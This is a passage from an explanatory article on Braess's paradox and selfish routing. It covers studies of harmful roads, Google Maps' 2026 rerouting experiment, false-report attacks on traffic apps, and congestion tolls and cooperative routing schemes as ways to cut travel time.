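Conversely, narrowing the road could cut everyone's journey from 56 minutes back to 50, provided the railway restored its trains. This could happen even if drivers had only one route. Closing an expressway while improving buses, as Seoul did, could shorten journeys in a similar way. To distinguish this effect from Braess's paradox, researchers would need to know how many former drivers had switched to public transport.

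### Searching street maps for harmful roads

In *The Price of Anarchy in Transportation Networks*, Youn, Jeong and Gastner (2007) used calculations to look for roads in Boston, London and New York whose closure would speed up traffic. They took each city's principal roads, with their lengths and numbers of lanes, from Google Maps, and assumed a speed limit of 35 miles an hour and a capacity of 2,000 vehicles an hour per lane. For each city they computed the equilibrium and the system optimum with all traffic going from a single origin to a single destination, then recomputed the equilibrium with each road segment closed in turn.

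| City | Junctions | Road segments | Trip | Highest price of anarchy | Segments whose closure shortens the trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 88 | 246 | Harvard Square to Boston Common | 1.30 | 6 |
| London | 82 | 217 | Borough to Farringdon | 1.24 | 7 |
| New York | 125 | 319 | Washington Market Park to Queens Midtown Tunnel | 1.28 | 12 |

The harmful segments make up between 2% and 4% of each map. According to *Scientific American*, those in Boston include parts of Charles and Main streets. Youn and colleagues don't report how many minutes each closure would save. They write that Boston's drivers waste 30% of their travel time, but a price of anarchy of 1.30 means that their trips take 30% longer than necessary, so the waste is 23% of their travel time. The table's figures come from the 2007 text, and Braess's bibliography lists a correction that the journal published in 2009.

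The calculation depends heavily on the assumptions that all 10,000 vehicles an hour in the Boston example make the same trip and that no other cars are on the roads. Real rush-hour drivers come from many places and go to many others. Youn and colleagues note that different starting points and destinations could change which closures help, and they ask for further work on this.

Their delay function is also very steep. It has the same form as the Bureau of Public Roads curve, but raises traffic to the tenth power instead of the fourth. When a road is 20% over capacity, the trip takes 2.2 times as long as on an empty road, compared with 1.3 times under the usual curve. Steeper curves allow a higher price of anarchy and a stronger paradox. But the model could also understate the effect, because it leaves out queues that spill back through junctions and block drivers who are going elsewhere.

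According to *The Price of Anarchy in Routing Games*, the price of anarchy in all three cities changes with the amount of traffic, as it does on Pigou's roads. It is 1 in light traffic, goes up and down at intermediate levels and returns to 1 in heavy traffic. Youn and colleagues explain the return to 1 in their simplified networks, where each road's travel time is a linear function of its traffic. When traffic is very heavy, the fixed part of the travel time hardly matters, so drivers who minimise their own time produce almost the same pattern as a planner who minimises the total. But *When is selfish routing bad?* proves that on some networks, even ones made only of parallel roads, the price of anarchy can keep moving between two values above 1, however much traffic there is. If closures help at all, they may help only at certain hours.

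Planners who model whole countries report the paradox much less often. sciencenorway.no's *Closing a road can reduce traffic* quotes Stefan Flügel of Norway's Institute of Transport Economics, who asked colleagues and concluded that it had almost never appeared in their simulations. The exception came in the early 1990s, when the institute's model of road projects in Oslo predicted that an extra lane on the E18 motorway, after two planned tunnels, would lengthen drivers' total travel time. Flügel adds that nobody at the institute has searched for the paradox, which would mean closing the roads in a large model one by one. Nagurney and Nagurney also cite a 1981 study by Fisk and Pallottino that found examples in Winnipeg's road network. Like those of Youn and colleagues, the Oslo and Winnipeg cases were calculated from real road networks rather than observed in traffic.

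### Estimates from recorded journeys

Later researchers replaced some of these assumptions with data. Zhang, Pourazarm and colleagues (2016), in *The Price of Anarchy in Transportation Networks*, used traffic data from eastern Massachusetts roads to estimate how many drivers travel between each pair of places and how drivers weigh delay when choosing a route. They computed the price of anarchy from the fitted model. This avoids the unrealistic assumption that all drivers make the same trip, but the system optimum still has to come from the model because nobody has observed the whole region driving that way.

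Barnabé Monnot, Francisco Benita and Georgios Piliouras based the Singapore estimate of 1.11 to 1.22 on the recorded daily journeys of thousands of commuters. It is an upper estimate because it includes all the delay that travellers cause one another, even the part that a perfect planner could not remove.

A high price of anarchy, like the one on Pigou's two roads, doesn't mean closing a road would help. Researchers can use data on journeys to estimate how much time drivers could save with better routes, but to find a harmful road they must also predict where drivers would go without it, or actually close it.

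### What would confirm a case

To confirm Braess's paradox, researchers would need to know that about the same number of people drove between the same places at the same hours before and after the closure. Counting cars on a few streets isn't enough, as the missing vehicles on Broadway show. A closure of a few weeks would give people little time to change jobs or homes, but it might also end before drivers settled into new routes. In the laboratory, some participants were still changing routes after dozens of rounds.

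Researchers would also need to record drivers' routes. If a link causes the paradox, as the shortcut does in the 4,000-driver network, closing it moves some of its drivers to roads with spare capacity. If the remaining roads became faster but drivers had not changed routes this way, the cause would probably be different, such as longer green lights or fewer drivers.

Under the strict definition of Braess's paradox, every group of drivers would have to get faster after a road closed, especially those who had used that road. Southbound taxis on Broadway did not get faster. Under Chen, Diao and Hu's broader definition, at least one group would have to get faster and none slower. An overall average can't show whether a closure meets either definition.

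The city should leave signals, lanes and bus services alone during the test, and it should compare speeds with those in a similar area, as New York did. Reopening the road would be a further check, because journeys should then lengthen again. Closing the road only in randomly chosen weeks would make day-to-day variation matter much less. Navigation companies already record routes and travel times, and they can remove a road from their directions without physically closing it.

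## What happened when navigation apps sent drivers another way?

For six months, Google changed where people drove in ten large US cities without closing a road, by altering the directions in Google Maps on some days and leaving them alone on others. Arora and Kreidieh, both engineers at Google Research, describe the experiment in *The power of collaboration* (2026). It comes closer to a test of misdirection than any road closure does, but Google picked detours that would add little or no time to drivers' trips.

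### How Google ran the experiment

In each city the researchers selected about 100 road segments that had regular jams or very heavy traffic at peak hours. On treatment days, Google Maps changed the weight it gave these segments so that it could rank routes that avoided them higher. It recommended a detour only if the detour took about as long and used similar kinds of road. The change altered the directions for fewer than 2% of the observed trips.

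The method resembles exaggerating a road's delay, which brought the 4,000-driver network to its system optimum at a factor of 2. But Google changed the calculation that ranks the routes, and Arora and Kreidieh don't mention any change to the travel times shown to drivers. Users could still choose any route the app displayed, as Roepel (2026) points out in *The Reason Why Google Maps Sometimes Gives You A Bad Route*. The experiment misdirected only drivers who assumed that the first route on the list was the fastest when it wasn't.

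The researchers alternated the whole city between altered and normal directions from one day to the next. Giving altered directions to a random half of the drivers would have been simpler, but drivers who leave a highway also make it faster for those who stay, so comparing the two halves would miss any gain they shared. Because a week has an odd number of days, strict alternation gives each day of the week altered directions one week and normal directions the next.

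Traffic speeds vary from day to day by much more than the effect the researchers were looking for, so they used a statistical model that estimates the effect for each city and hour together with an overall effect. The estimate for a city or hour with few data therefore relies partly on data from other cities and hours.

### How much faster the roads became

Speeds rose by about 2% on the targeted segments and by about 0.35% across all the affected roads, including those that took the extra cars. *Mapy Google celowo kierowały na objazdy. Zaskakujący test w miastach*, an article on the Polish news site Interia, also gives figures for two cities and for whole trips.

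| What changed | Change with altered directions | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Speed on targeted segments, all cities | about +2% | Arora and Kreidieh |
| Speed on targeted segments, Los Angeles | about +4.6% | Interia |
| Speed on targeted segments, Atlanta | +3.3% | Interia |
| Fuel consumption rate on targeted segments | –0.5% to –1% | Arora and Kreidieh |
| Speed on all affected roads | about +0.35% | Arora and Kreidieh |
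| Speed on all affected roads, peak hours | about +0.5% | Arora and Kreidieh |
| Duration of the average trip | about –0.7% | Interia |

If targeted segments are 2% faster, a driver who spends ten minutes on them saves about 12 seconds. Cutting a 30-minute trip by 0.7% saves about 13 seconds.

The press accounts disagree about which trips became 0.7% shorter. Interia applies the figure to the average trip, and Roepel to cars in the congested areas. Roepel's reading fits the road speeds better. If roads are 0.35% faster, a trip that uses them evenly is only 0.35% shorter. A trip that spends a little over a third of its time on targeted segments would be 0.7% shorter even if speeds on every other road stayed the same.

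Reported emissions savings differ too. Arora and Kreidieh cite potential savings of thousands of tons of CO2 equivalent per city per year, while Roepel gives about 1,000 tons per city without stating a period. A typical American car emits 4 to 5 tons a year, so 1,000 tons is about what 200 cars emit in a year. Either saving is small for a large city, but changing the directions also cost very little.

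### Why a few detours can matter

Diverting a few cars helps most when a road is over capacity. On the Bureau of Public Roads curve, removing 1% of cars cuts travel time by about half a percent on a road at capacity, and by 1.7% on a road carrying one and a half times its capacity. Speeding up traffic by 2% on the overloaded road would require removing only a little over 1% of its cars. The altered trips in Google's experiment were under 2% of all trips, but they all avoided the same hundred or so segments, so those segments may have lost a larger share of their traffic.

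Cook, Kreidieh and colleagues (2026), in *The Network-Wide Effects of Congestion Pricing*, found a similarly steep relation in New York, using Google Maps data. After the city began charging $9 to drive into the centre of Manhattan, speeds there rose by 11%. They also rose outside the toll zone, especially on roads that drivers often take to reach it. However, unlike a detour, which moves cars to another road, a toll can take them off the road altogether.

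The detours can save much of the wasted time without reaching the system optimum. Çolak, Lima and González, in *Understanding congested travel in urban areas*, simulated central routing that gives varying weight to the good of all drivers, and found that a moderate weight is enough for significant savings. The same is true of Pigou's two roads. If drivers count only half of the delay they cause others, two thirds take the short road and the average trip takes 46.7 minutes, which saves 13.3 of a possible 15 minutes compared with equilibrium.

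### Did the rerouted drivers gain?

Arora and Kreidieh write that the gains benefit all road users, including people who don't use the app. But their results are speeds and fuel consumption on roads, and a higher speed doesn't guarantee a quicker trip. A driver who switches from a 20-kilometre highway route at 50 kilometres an hour to a 25-kilometre route at 60 drives faster but takes 25 minutes instead of 24. The researchers would have to compare whole trips to find out whether the rerouted drivers gained.

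Interia gives an example from San Francisco, where Google sent some drivers from the highway US 101 to the parallel I-280. Drivers who stayed on US 101 saved tens of seconds, while those on I-280 hardly noticed a difference. *Googlova navigacija vas nalašč pelje po počasnejši poti*, in the Slovenian computer magazine Monitor, describes the experiment as giving some drivers slightly slower routes to lower the average travel time, with Google choosing whom to sacrifice.

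A made-up example shows how large the gains and losses might be. Suppose 5,100 drivers use a crowded highway and 3,000 use a quieter one beside it, and both trips take 40 minutes. Each car that leaves the crowded highway shortens the trip there by 0.004 minutes, and each car that joins the quieter one lengthens the trip there by 0.001 minutes. If an app moves 100 drivers, the 5,000 who stay save 24 seconds each, a total of 2,000 minutes. The 3,100 drivers now on the quieter highway lose 6 seconds each, a total of 310 minutes.

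Rerouting 100 drivers to the quieter highway cuts total travel time by 1,690 minutes, but 3,100 people arrive slightly later. They are the 100 rerouted drivers and the 3,000 who were already on that highway, and each loses the same amount of time. When two parallel roads are at equilibrium and both slow down with traffic, moving drivers from one to the other always makes some journeys longer. Google's promise that all road users benefit would have to hold for the 3,000 drivers who were not rerouted too.

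Real traffic isn't always at equilibrium, and some drivers stay on a jammed road out of habit. App users are less likely to do this, because the app's ordinary directions would already have sent them on any detour that was clearly faster.

A detour could help everybody if jams on the targeted segments had also been blocking other roads, an effect the usual delay functions leave out. In Atlanta, the altered directions moved cars from the central highway to many segments around the edge of the city, each of which gained only a little traffic. Arora and Kreidieh write that these roads "maintained higher average speeds" even as they carried more vehicles. This may mean only that the roads stayed faster than the bottlenecks the cars had left.

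Google could settle the question with its own records. For treatment days, it can calculate which trips the ordinary directions would have sent through a targeted segment. It could compare the durations of those trips with those of similar trips on normal days, and do the same for trips that had always used the detour roads. If neither group's trips took longer on average, the altered directions would have helped everyone in the sense that neither group was worse off.

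The experiment doesn't test Braess's paradox, since it closed no roads and Google chose detours on similar roads that took about the same time. It also doesn't show how drivers would react to much slower detours. In the 4,000-driver network, the system optimum keeps 3,500 drivers on routes 22.5 minutes slower than the one hidden from them. Drivers rarely notice a few extra seconds, but an app that delayed them this much would soon lose its users.

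### Would the gain last?

If the altered directions became permanent, the faster highways might attract extra cars, an effect called induced demand that Duranton and Turner found on new interstate lanes. An experiment that switches directions every day can't detect this, because nobody can plan around a faster highway when the directions keep changing, and people need months or years to change their habits, jobs or homes.

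The switching could also have made the measured gain too small. A driver who found a good detour on Tuesday may have taken it again on Wednesday without being told to, which would have improved traffic a little on the normal days too.

In their summary, Arora and Kreidieh do not mention any notice to drivers or city authorities. Any lack of notice matters for consent but probably had little effect on traffic, because drivers who knew that the app might delay them by a few seconds would have little reason to switch to another.

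In 2018, the traffic researcher Alexandre Bayen, who later worked with Google on the experiment, argued that apps should deliberately spread drivers over different routes. According to Route Fifty's *The Perfect Selfishness of Mapping Apps* (2018), this would require rival companies to work together, and they might not like it. Google has now shown that one company can act alone, at least on a small scale.

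### What apps do on an ordinary day

Google's experiment compared altered directions with ordinary ones, which already change where people drive. *Quantifying the sustainability impact of Google Maps* (Cabannes, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2021) estimated the effect of ordinary directions by simulating Salt Lake City's traffic car by car. In the simulation, app users saved an average of 6.5% of their travel time and 1.7% of their CO2 emissions. Those whom the app moved off their original route saved 12.5% and 3.4%.

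These savings are much larger than the 0.7% from the experiment, but the two figures measure different things. The Salt Lake City study compares app users with the same people without the app, and an app can save its users time while adding to other people's delays. The experiment measured the further gain from having Google take those delays into account.

An app's advantage can also shrink as more people get it, just as the informed drivers' advantage in the 4,000-driver network shrank when news of the shortcut spread. Route Fifty reports a worry that the benefits of real apps, for users and non-users alike, could disappear as more drivers become informed.

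Navigation apps can burden small streets with extra traffic. Jérôme Thai, Nicolas Laurent-Brouty and Bayen calculated what would happen on the Los Angeles road network as the share of drivers with an app grew. According to their results, quoted in Boing Boing's *GPS routing increases city throughput by shifting traffic jams onto residential streets* (2018), total distance driven fell because the routing was more efficient, but the share of app users who spent 10 to 20 minutes of their trip on low-capacity roads rose sharply. Each additional 10% of drivers with an app made a large difference to residential streets because these had carried so little traffic before.

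In January 2018, Leonia, a small New Jersey borough near the George Washington Bridge to Manhattan, closed about 60 side streets to non-residents at rush hour because apps were sending commuters through them on the way to the bridge. In Braess's example of the old German town, a similar ban did not lengthen through drivers' trips. But in Leonia, banned drivers who moved back to the main roads would have slowed traffic there, so the ban that helped residents probably made commuters' trips somewhat longer.

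In *Algorithmic navigation reduces route diversity and amplifies emissions inequality in cities*, simulations show traffic concentrating on fewer roads when many drivers follow an app. This can be true even though app users in Los Angeles spread onto side streets. Drivers without an app may each have a favourite route between two places, while an app gives many of them the same one. If that route includes a residential street, the street fills up. Traffic also concentrated in simplified simulations that didn't use a real city's map, so the effect doesn't depend on any one street plan.

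Rerouting can also reduce air pollution near homes. *Who Breathes the Detour?* (2026) simulates traffic and air pollution on a July evening in the Swiss village of Schattdorf, which has several parallel routes. With no rerouting, nitrogen dioxide near homes was highest in a cluster of streets in the south-west. When 5% of vehicles could change route in each six-minute interval, most of this hotspot disappeared. Raising the share to 10% or 15% made no further difference, because the vehicles with a faster alternative had already switched. Carbon monoxide barely changed.

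The Schattdorf result gives some support to the idea that rerouting a small share of cars can produce most of the benefit, but it comes from a single simulated run in one village, and a village with only one main road would have little to gain. The rerouted cars there also took faster routes, so their drivers' interests did not conflict with the common interest.

### When everyone switches at once

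Apps can cause new jams if many drivers react to the same information at the same time. Old travel times can produce this overreaction, as the earlier two-road example showed. Bianchin and Pasqualetti (2020) proved in *Routing Apps May Deteriorate Performance in Traffic Networks* that overreaction can also occur when the information is perfectly current.

In their example, cars arrive at a steady rate and choose between two identical highways. When both are congested, each lets out a fixed number of cars per minute, however many are waiting. Let $z$ be the number of extra cars on highway B compared with highway A, $r$ the share of arriving drivers who take A, and $\lambda$ the rate at which cars arrive. With suitable units,

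$$\frac{dz}{dt} = (1-2r)\lambda, \qquad \frac{dr}{dt} = r(1-r)z.$$

In the first equation, B's excess shrinks whenever more than half of the drivers choose A. In the second, drivers keep moving towards A as long as B is more crowded.

Suppose B is more crowded at first. The share of drivers taking A rises until the two highways hold the same number of cars. Most drivers are then taking A, so it keeps filling even as some begin to return to B. A is most crowded when drivers again split evenly, and because it is still more crowded than B, the share taking A keeps falling. If 90% of drivers take A when the two highways hold the same number of cars, then 10% do the next time this happens, and 90% the time after that.

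The swings never die out, because the quantity $\tfrac12 z^2 - \lambda\ln\big(r(1-r)\big)$ stays constant. (One of its signs is wrong in the paper, but the argument holds once the sign is corrected.) Like a frictionless pendulum, the system passes through its resting point at full speed and never stops there.

The swings fade in light traffic. An uncongested highway lets out more cars the more it holds, so any difference between the two highways shrinks. For congested traffic, Bianchin and Pasqualetti propose steadying the system by controlling how quickly drivers react, which an app could do by changing how often it updates its suggestions. Their model doesn't let a queue on one highway back up through a junction onto another road, so it can't capture every way such swings would affect a city.

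Google's experiment avoided this problem by changing the directions of fewer than 2% of trips. Suddenly changing the message to everyone can produce a much larger swing, as it did among AI agents in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026). The agents chose repeatedly between two roads. In some runs, an advisory with a warning pointed them to the less crowded road, and most of them stayed off that road. After 30 rounds, the experimenters replaced the advisory with plain numerical reports.

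In the next round, 96% to 100% of the agents moved to the road that had been almost empty, and the average trip took 94 to 100 minutes. The swings then shrank, and trips in rounds 36 to 50 averaged 67 to 74 minutes. When the experimenters made the opposite switch in messages, no agent took the recommended road in the first round, and the average trip took 100 minutes. The average was still 91 to 96 minutes in rounds 36 to 50.

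According to the title, people who receive such a warning do take the less crowded road. The agents may all have expected the others to follow the tip, which would be wrong if they all reasoned that way. Human drivers differ more in habits and judgment, which can keep them from all switching roads at once.

### False traffic reports from outsiders

Outsiders can also change what drivers see when an app relies on reports from its users. Ben Sinai, Partush and colleagues (2014), in *Exploiting Social Navigation*, got Waze to display a traffic jam that did not exist. The app then switched its recommendation from a 1.5-kilometre route that took 3 minutes to a 1.6-kilometre route that took 4. The researchers worked on a university campus in Haifa and kept away from major roads to mislead as few people as possible. They suggested that the company check users' reported locations with their mobile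 phone carriers.

False reports could do more harm across a city than one extra minute on a campus road. Waniek, Raman and colleagues (2020), in *Traffic networks are vulnerable to disinformation attacks*, simulated a day of traffic in Chicago with false reports about ten locations chosen to cause disruption. When half of the drivers believed the reports and avoided those places, 9.28% of drivers took longer than before and 7.33% arrived sooner. With ten random locations, 5.49% of drivers were slower and 5.57% were faster.

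The number of trips that took at least an hour longer rose from about 1,100 when a quarter of drivers avoided the locations to about 29,300 when three quarters did. The share of drivers who would actually avoid them is uncertain. In a survey of 3,301 people, 89% rated their likelihood of following a text message about an accident at 6 or more out of 10, but people don't always do what they say they will.

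Waniek and colleagues attribute the faster trips to Braess's paradox, which they describe as closing streets and thereby shortening some drivers' trips. This is much looser than the strict meaning. If some drivers falsely believed that Pigou's short road was blocked, the others would also have faster trips, even though the paradox can't occur in his network.

False reports can even lower total travel time by accident. The false report about the route through B did so in the 4,000-driver network, although every driver who believed it lost time.

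## Can the same time be saved without misleading anyone?

Closing the shortcut in the 4,000-driver network recovers almost all of the wasted time without deceiving anyone. Every trip drops from 80 minutes to 65. The system optimum, which the planner could reach by hiding the shortcut from 3,500 drivers, averages 64.7 minutes. The closure saves 60,000 of the 61,250 minutes that drivers could save each morning.

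With fewer than 3,000 drivers, closing the shortcut lengthens every trip. With exactly 3,000, trips take 60 minutes whether it is open or closed, but the average would fall to 56.3 minutes if half the drivers used the shortcut and the rest kept to the old routes. A city that wants this saving has to let only some drivers use the shortcut.

### Paying for the delay

Tolls can save the same time without misleading anyone by charging drivers for the delay they cause others. At the system optimum, one more driver on a narrow road would add 22.5 minutes to the others' combined time. The authorities therefore charge the money equivalent of 22.5 minutes on each narrow road, which is $7.50 for somebody who values an hour at $20. A driver on an old route spends 67.5 minutes and pays one toll, while a driver on the shortcut spends 45 minutes and pays two. Counting each toll as 22.5 minutes, both trips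 take 90 minutes, so nobody gains by switching and 500 drivers stay on the shortcut.

Such tolls produce the system optimum on any network, because drivers who add the toll to their travel time compare the sums $t(x) + x\,t'(x)$, which are equal across the routes used at the optimum. Exaggerating congestion by a factor of 2 had the same effect on traffic, but it relied on a delay that didn't exist. *Transportation Network Analysis, Volume I* uses the same equivalence to compute the system optimum with a program that finds equilibria, by replacing each delay function $t(x)$ with $t(x) + x\,t'(x)$.

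Before the toll, however, every trip took 80 minutes, and now the time and toll together are equivalent to 90. Drivers arrive sooner but pay more than the saved time is worth to them, so they gain only if they get the revenue back. The revenue is worth 25.3 minutes per driver, and returning it in equal shares lowers the total to the equivalent of 64.7 minutes on every route. Drivers break even once they get back about 40% of the revenue, but they need almost 99% to do better than with a simple closure.

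A planner who knows which road causes the problem can charge much less. A toll on the shortcut alone, worth 22.5 minutes of a driver's time, also puts 500 drivers there. Every trip then totals 67.5 minutes, including the toll, even if the authorities keep all the money. The table compares these measures, in minutes, for drivers who all value time equally.

| Measure | Trip over the shortcut | Trip by an old route | Time plus toll | Time plus toll after an equal refund |
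|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut open and free | 80 | – | 80 | 80 |
| Shortcut closed | – | 65 | 65 | 65 |
| Toll on both narrow roads | 45 | 67.5 | 90 | 64.7 |
| Toll on the shortcut only | 45 | 67.5 | 67.5 | 64.7 |

### What New York's toll has done

Since 5 January 2025, most car drivers have paid $9 to enter Manhattan below 60th Street at peak times and $2.25 overnight. The Metropolitan Transportation Authority (MTA), which runs the city's subways and buses, collects the money. The charge is a flat fee for entering an area, so it only loosely resembles the model's tolls.

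The MTA's *Congestion Relief Zone Tolling First Evaluation Report* (2026) gives the official first-year figures. From January to October 2025, about 11% fewer vehicles entered the zone than the MTA would have expected without the toll, and from January to September vehicles covered 7.1% fewer miles inside it than a year before. Speeds at peak toll hours rose by 4.6%. The gains were larger on the bridges and tunnels leading in, where morning speeds rose by 23% on average and by 51% in the Holland Tunnel, from 10.8 miles an hour to 16.2. Some drivers also moved their trips, and more vehicles entered between 4 and 5 in the morning, just before the peak charge begins, than before the toll.

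Traffic has not risen again. In the first half of 2026, an average of 478,218 vehicles a day entered the tolled zone, 1.0% fewer than a year earlier, according to the MTA's *Bridges & Tunnels Committee Meeting* (2026). Petrol prices rose by nearly 19%, according to the same papers, and this may explain some of the fall.

It is less clear how much faster the streets are. SparkyData's *Twenty months of the toll* (2026) notes that the city's measure of yellow-taxi speeds fell to 6.5 miles an hour, the lowest in its open records, while the Google Maps study by Cook and colleagues put the zone's speeds about 11% above what they would have been without the toll. The figures measure different things. The MTA's 4.6% compares one year with the next, and congestion was rising elsewhere. ITS Digest's *INRIX* (2026) reports that in 2025, according to the traffic-data company INRIX, congestion rose in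 254 of 290 American cities and stayed flat in New York. A before-and-after comparison would therefore understate the effect of the toll.

For drivers who pay, the time saved is usually worth less than the toll. Somebody who covers three miles at the Holland Tunnel's morning speeds saves 5.6 minutes compared with 2024. That is worth $9 only to a driver who values an hour at nearly $100, and no other crossing sped up as much. Drivers who never enter the zone save time without paying the toll. The MTA cites a report by the Regional Plan Association and the navigation app Waze, in which delays fell by 10% in the Bronx and 14% in parts of Bergen County, New Jersey.

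The revenue goes to public transport, so drivers benefit only if they or their families use it, or if better trains take other cars off the road. Expenses also took up 19% of the revenue in the first nine months, $96.4 million of $507 million, according to the MTA. If expenses took the same share of tolls on the two narrow roads, refunding the rest equally would leave each driver at 69.5 minutes, better than 80 but worse than closing the shortcut.

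### Steering the drivers who cooperate

A city could instead ask some drivers to take assigned routes, knowing that everyone else will choose whichever route is then fastest. Game theorists call this Stackelberg routing, after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, who studied markets in which one firm moves first and the others respond. It can produce the same traffic as misdirection, but the drivers who cooperate know what they are agreeing to.

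On Pigou's two roads, the city would send the cooperating drivers down the long road, where their trip would take 60 minutes, the same as at equilibrium. With 250 cooperating drivers, the average trip falls to 48.8 minutes, and with 500 it reaches the optimum of 45.

The general rule is to work out the system optimum, then assign cooperating drivers to its slowest routes first. Roughgarden proved that on parallel roads, however steeply delays rise, this keeps total travel time within $1/\alpha$ times the optimum, where $\alpha$ is the share of drivers who cooperate. If half cooperate, the total is at most twice the optimum. If none do, it could be any multiple of the optimum.

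Kaporis, Politopoulou and Spirakis (2005), in *The price of Optimum in Stackelberg games*, give a simple method for finding the smallest share of traffic a leader must control to reach the optimum on parallel roads. On Pigou's roads that share is half. In the 4,000-driver network it is seven eighths, because any driver free to choose takes the shortcut. If fewer drivers cooperate than the optimum requires, finding the best routes for them is NP-hard even on parallel roads with straight-line delays.

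Cooperation may not last, and *TASR* (trust-aware Stackelberg routing, 2024) is a method designed around this problem. In its model, drivers who repeatedly get slower routes than selfish drivers lose trust in the system and eventually opt out. *TASR* also criticizes studies that assume only automated cars will follow recommended routes, since some human drivers would too.

### Limiting how much slower a route may be

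People may cooperate more readily if nobody has to take a very long detour. Jahn, Möhring and colleagues (2005), in *System-Optimal Routing of Traffic Flows with User Constraints in Networks with Congestion*, proposed minimising total travel time using only routes that are not much longer than the shortest one. As Morandi describes it, the planner gives every road a fixed "normal length", uses these lengths to find the shortest route for each trip, and drops any route that is longer by more than a set percentage. In calculations on real road networks, Jahn and colleagues found that this gives a lower total travel time than the equilibrium and is much fairer than the pure system optimum.

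Much depends on how the planner defines normal length. If the planner uses travel times on empty roads, the shortcut route in the 4,000-driver network has a length of zero and each old route a length of 45 minutes. Any percentage limit meant to protect drivers from detours then rules out the old routes and forces all 4,000 drivers onto the shortcut. This is the worst pattern available, and each trip takes 80 minutes.

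Equilibrium travel times are a much better measure of route length. On this basis, the shortcut route is 80 minutes long and the old routes are 85, only 6.25% longer, so a 7% limit permits the system optimum. Schulz (2006) proves in *Efficiency and Fairness of System-Optimal Routing with User Constraints* that this choice makes the resulting traffic both efficient and fair. Even so, under the 7% limit, drivers on the old routes take 67.5 minutes, 50% longer than the 45 minutes on the shortcut.

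The planner could limit this actual gap directly, so that no trip takes over 10% longer than the fastest route open at that moment. But the old routes meet this limit only when at least 3,500 drivers take the shortcut. With 3,500 on it, the shortcut takes 75 minutes and the old routes take 82.5, for an average of 75.9. The limit therefore gives up almost three quarters of the saving, whereas closing the shortcut gives every driver the same 65-minute trip.

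### True reports, with and without tolls

An app could also report truthfully how much longer each route takes than when it is empty. Brown shows that drivers who dislike such slowdowns choose the same routes as drivers who care to some degree about the delays they cause others. In the 4,000-driver network, suppose that every driver disregards half of the time a road takes when empty. A 67.5-minute trip by an old route includes 45 fixed minutes, so it feels like 45 minutes. A 45-minute trip over the shortcut also feels like 45, because all of that time is due to traffic. Traffic therefore settles at the system optimum without tolls or false information.

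That works only if people would give up 22.5 minutes a day to avoid feeling held up, and Brown gives no measurements of how much real drivers dislike slowdowns. Full disclosure isn't always safe either. If the planner doesn't know how strongly drivers react, Brown's guarantee for parallel roads covers only reports up to half strength when delay rises linearly with traffic, and up to four fifths when it rises with the fourth power.

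Tolls can keep accurate information from increasing total travel time. Drivers who can't tell which of Pigou's roads is the short one split evenly and do better than informed drivers. If the planner tells them which road is short and puts a toll worth 30 minutes on it, they still split evenly. More generally, Ferguson, Brown and Marden prove in *Information Signalling with Concurrent Monetary Incentives in Bayesian Congestion Games* that no public message can increase total travel time if the planner sets the best tolls for whatever message drivers have received.

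They also give an example in which neither tolls nor full information shortens the average trip alone. Times are in minutes beyond a clear run on the second road. The first road takes 40 minutes plus 40 times the share of drivers on it. The second takes 40 times its share, and closures and detours add 80 on half of all days. Without news, drivers split evenly and average 60 minutes. No toll can improve on that, because an even split is already best when drivers don't know the day's conditions. Full information also leaves the average at 60. But full information with a fixed toll worth 20 minutes on the first road lowers it to 57.5, and a toll that changes with the news lowers it to 55. Private recommendations could reach 55 without a toll, but only by withholding the day's conditions from drivers.

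### How many drivers would volunteer?

There is little evidence on how many drivers would knowingly take a slower route to help others. Most participants in Lu's laboratory experiment followed the advice, but it was in their own interest. Gisches and Rapoport's experiment comes closer to testing this. The new routes were better for each participant but worse for the group, and about 12% of the participants with full feedback still used the old routes at the end.

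If 12% of the 4,000 drivers volunteered to avoid the shortcut, each of these 480 drivers would need 82.6 minutes, 2.6 more than if nobody volunteered, and everyone else would need 75.2 minutes. As with the hidden shortcut, drivers on the old routes lose time, compared with everyone taking the shortcut, unless there are at least 1,000 of them. A planner could ask for pledges that take effect only when enough people have signed up, but each signer would still save time by breaking the pledge.

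According to the University of Minnesota's *Real-time marginal cost estimation for eco-routing navigation guidance*, Google Maps has introduced a default mode that suggests the route with the lowest CO2 emissions for the driver's own car, even if it is not the fastest. The project's leader, Michael Levin, found in earlier work that if many drivers took such routes, total emissions could be higher than if they all minimised their travel time, because each driver ignores the congestion, and so the emissions, they add for others. Levin's team is working on guidance that counts these effects. The share of drivers who keep the default would be some evidence of how willing they are to accept a slower route, though many people never change a default.

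### Who carries the extra minutes?

Whether the system optimum is unfair depends on what it is compared with. Every driver's trip is shorter than in the 80-minute equilibrium, but compared with closing the shortcut, 3,500 drivers each travel 2.5 minutes longer so that the other 500 can save 20 minutes each.

Drivers could save the time without being misled by taking turns on the shortcut. If they were split into eight equal groups, with one group using it each day, each driver would make seven trips of 67.5 minutes and one of 45 over eight days. That totals 517.5 minutes, compared with 520 if the road were closed. Each driver would save only 2.5 minutes every eight days, but could save 22.5 minutes by breaking the rota on any of the other seven days, so the city would need cameras to enforce it. At this level of traffic, closing the road is plainly better. With 3,000 drivers, taking turns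 on alternate days would save each driver an average of 3.75 minutes a day, which might justify the cameras.

An app that picked 500 drivers at random every morning would share the shortcut less evenly. Over 240 working days, a driver would get it 30 times on average, but one who got it 20 times would spend seven and a half hours more on the road than one who got it 40 times. Real detours may be shared even less evenly. If Google made its altered directions permanent, a commuter whose usual route includes a targeted segment could get the detour every morning, while a commuter on another route never would. Google could track the minutes each user has lost and spread the losses more evenly.

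A toll lets drivers pay for a faster trip, which favours people with money, but a refund can compensate the others. Suppose 500 drivers value an hour at $40, the other 3,500 value it at $12, and the shortcut costs $6. The 500 pay because saving 22.5 minutes is worth $15 to them. The others take the old routes because the saving is worth only $4.50 to them. If the revenue is shared equally among all drivers, each receives 75 cents, which is worth 3.75 minutes to those on the old routes. Their 67.5-minute trip is then equivalent to one of 63.75 minutes, which is better than the 65 minutes it would take if the shortcut were closed. Without the refund, they would lose 2.5 minutes so that richer drivers could save time.

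A federal appeals court rejected two suburban counties' claims that New York City's congestion toll is discriminatory and unconstitutionally restricts the right to travel, according to Law360's *2nd Circ. Rejects Bid To End NYC's Congestion Pricing*. Nessen's (2026) *Trump said congestion pricing would end NYC* reports that the federal government, which had tried to end the toll, now offers other cities $100 million for anti-congestion measures, including similar charges.

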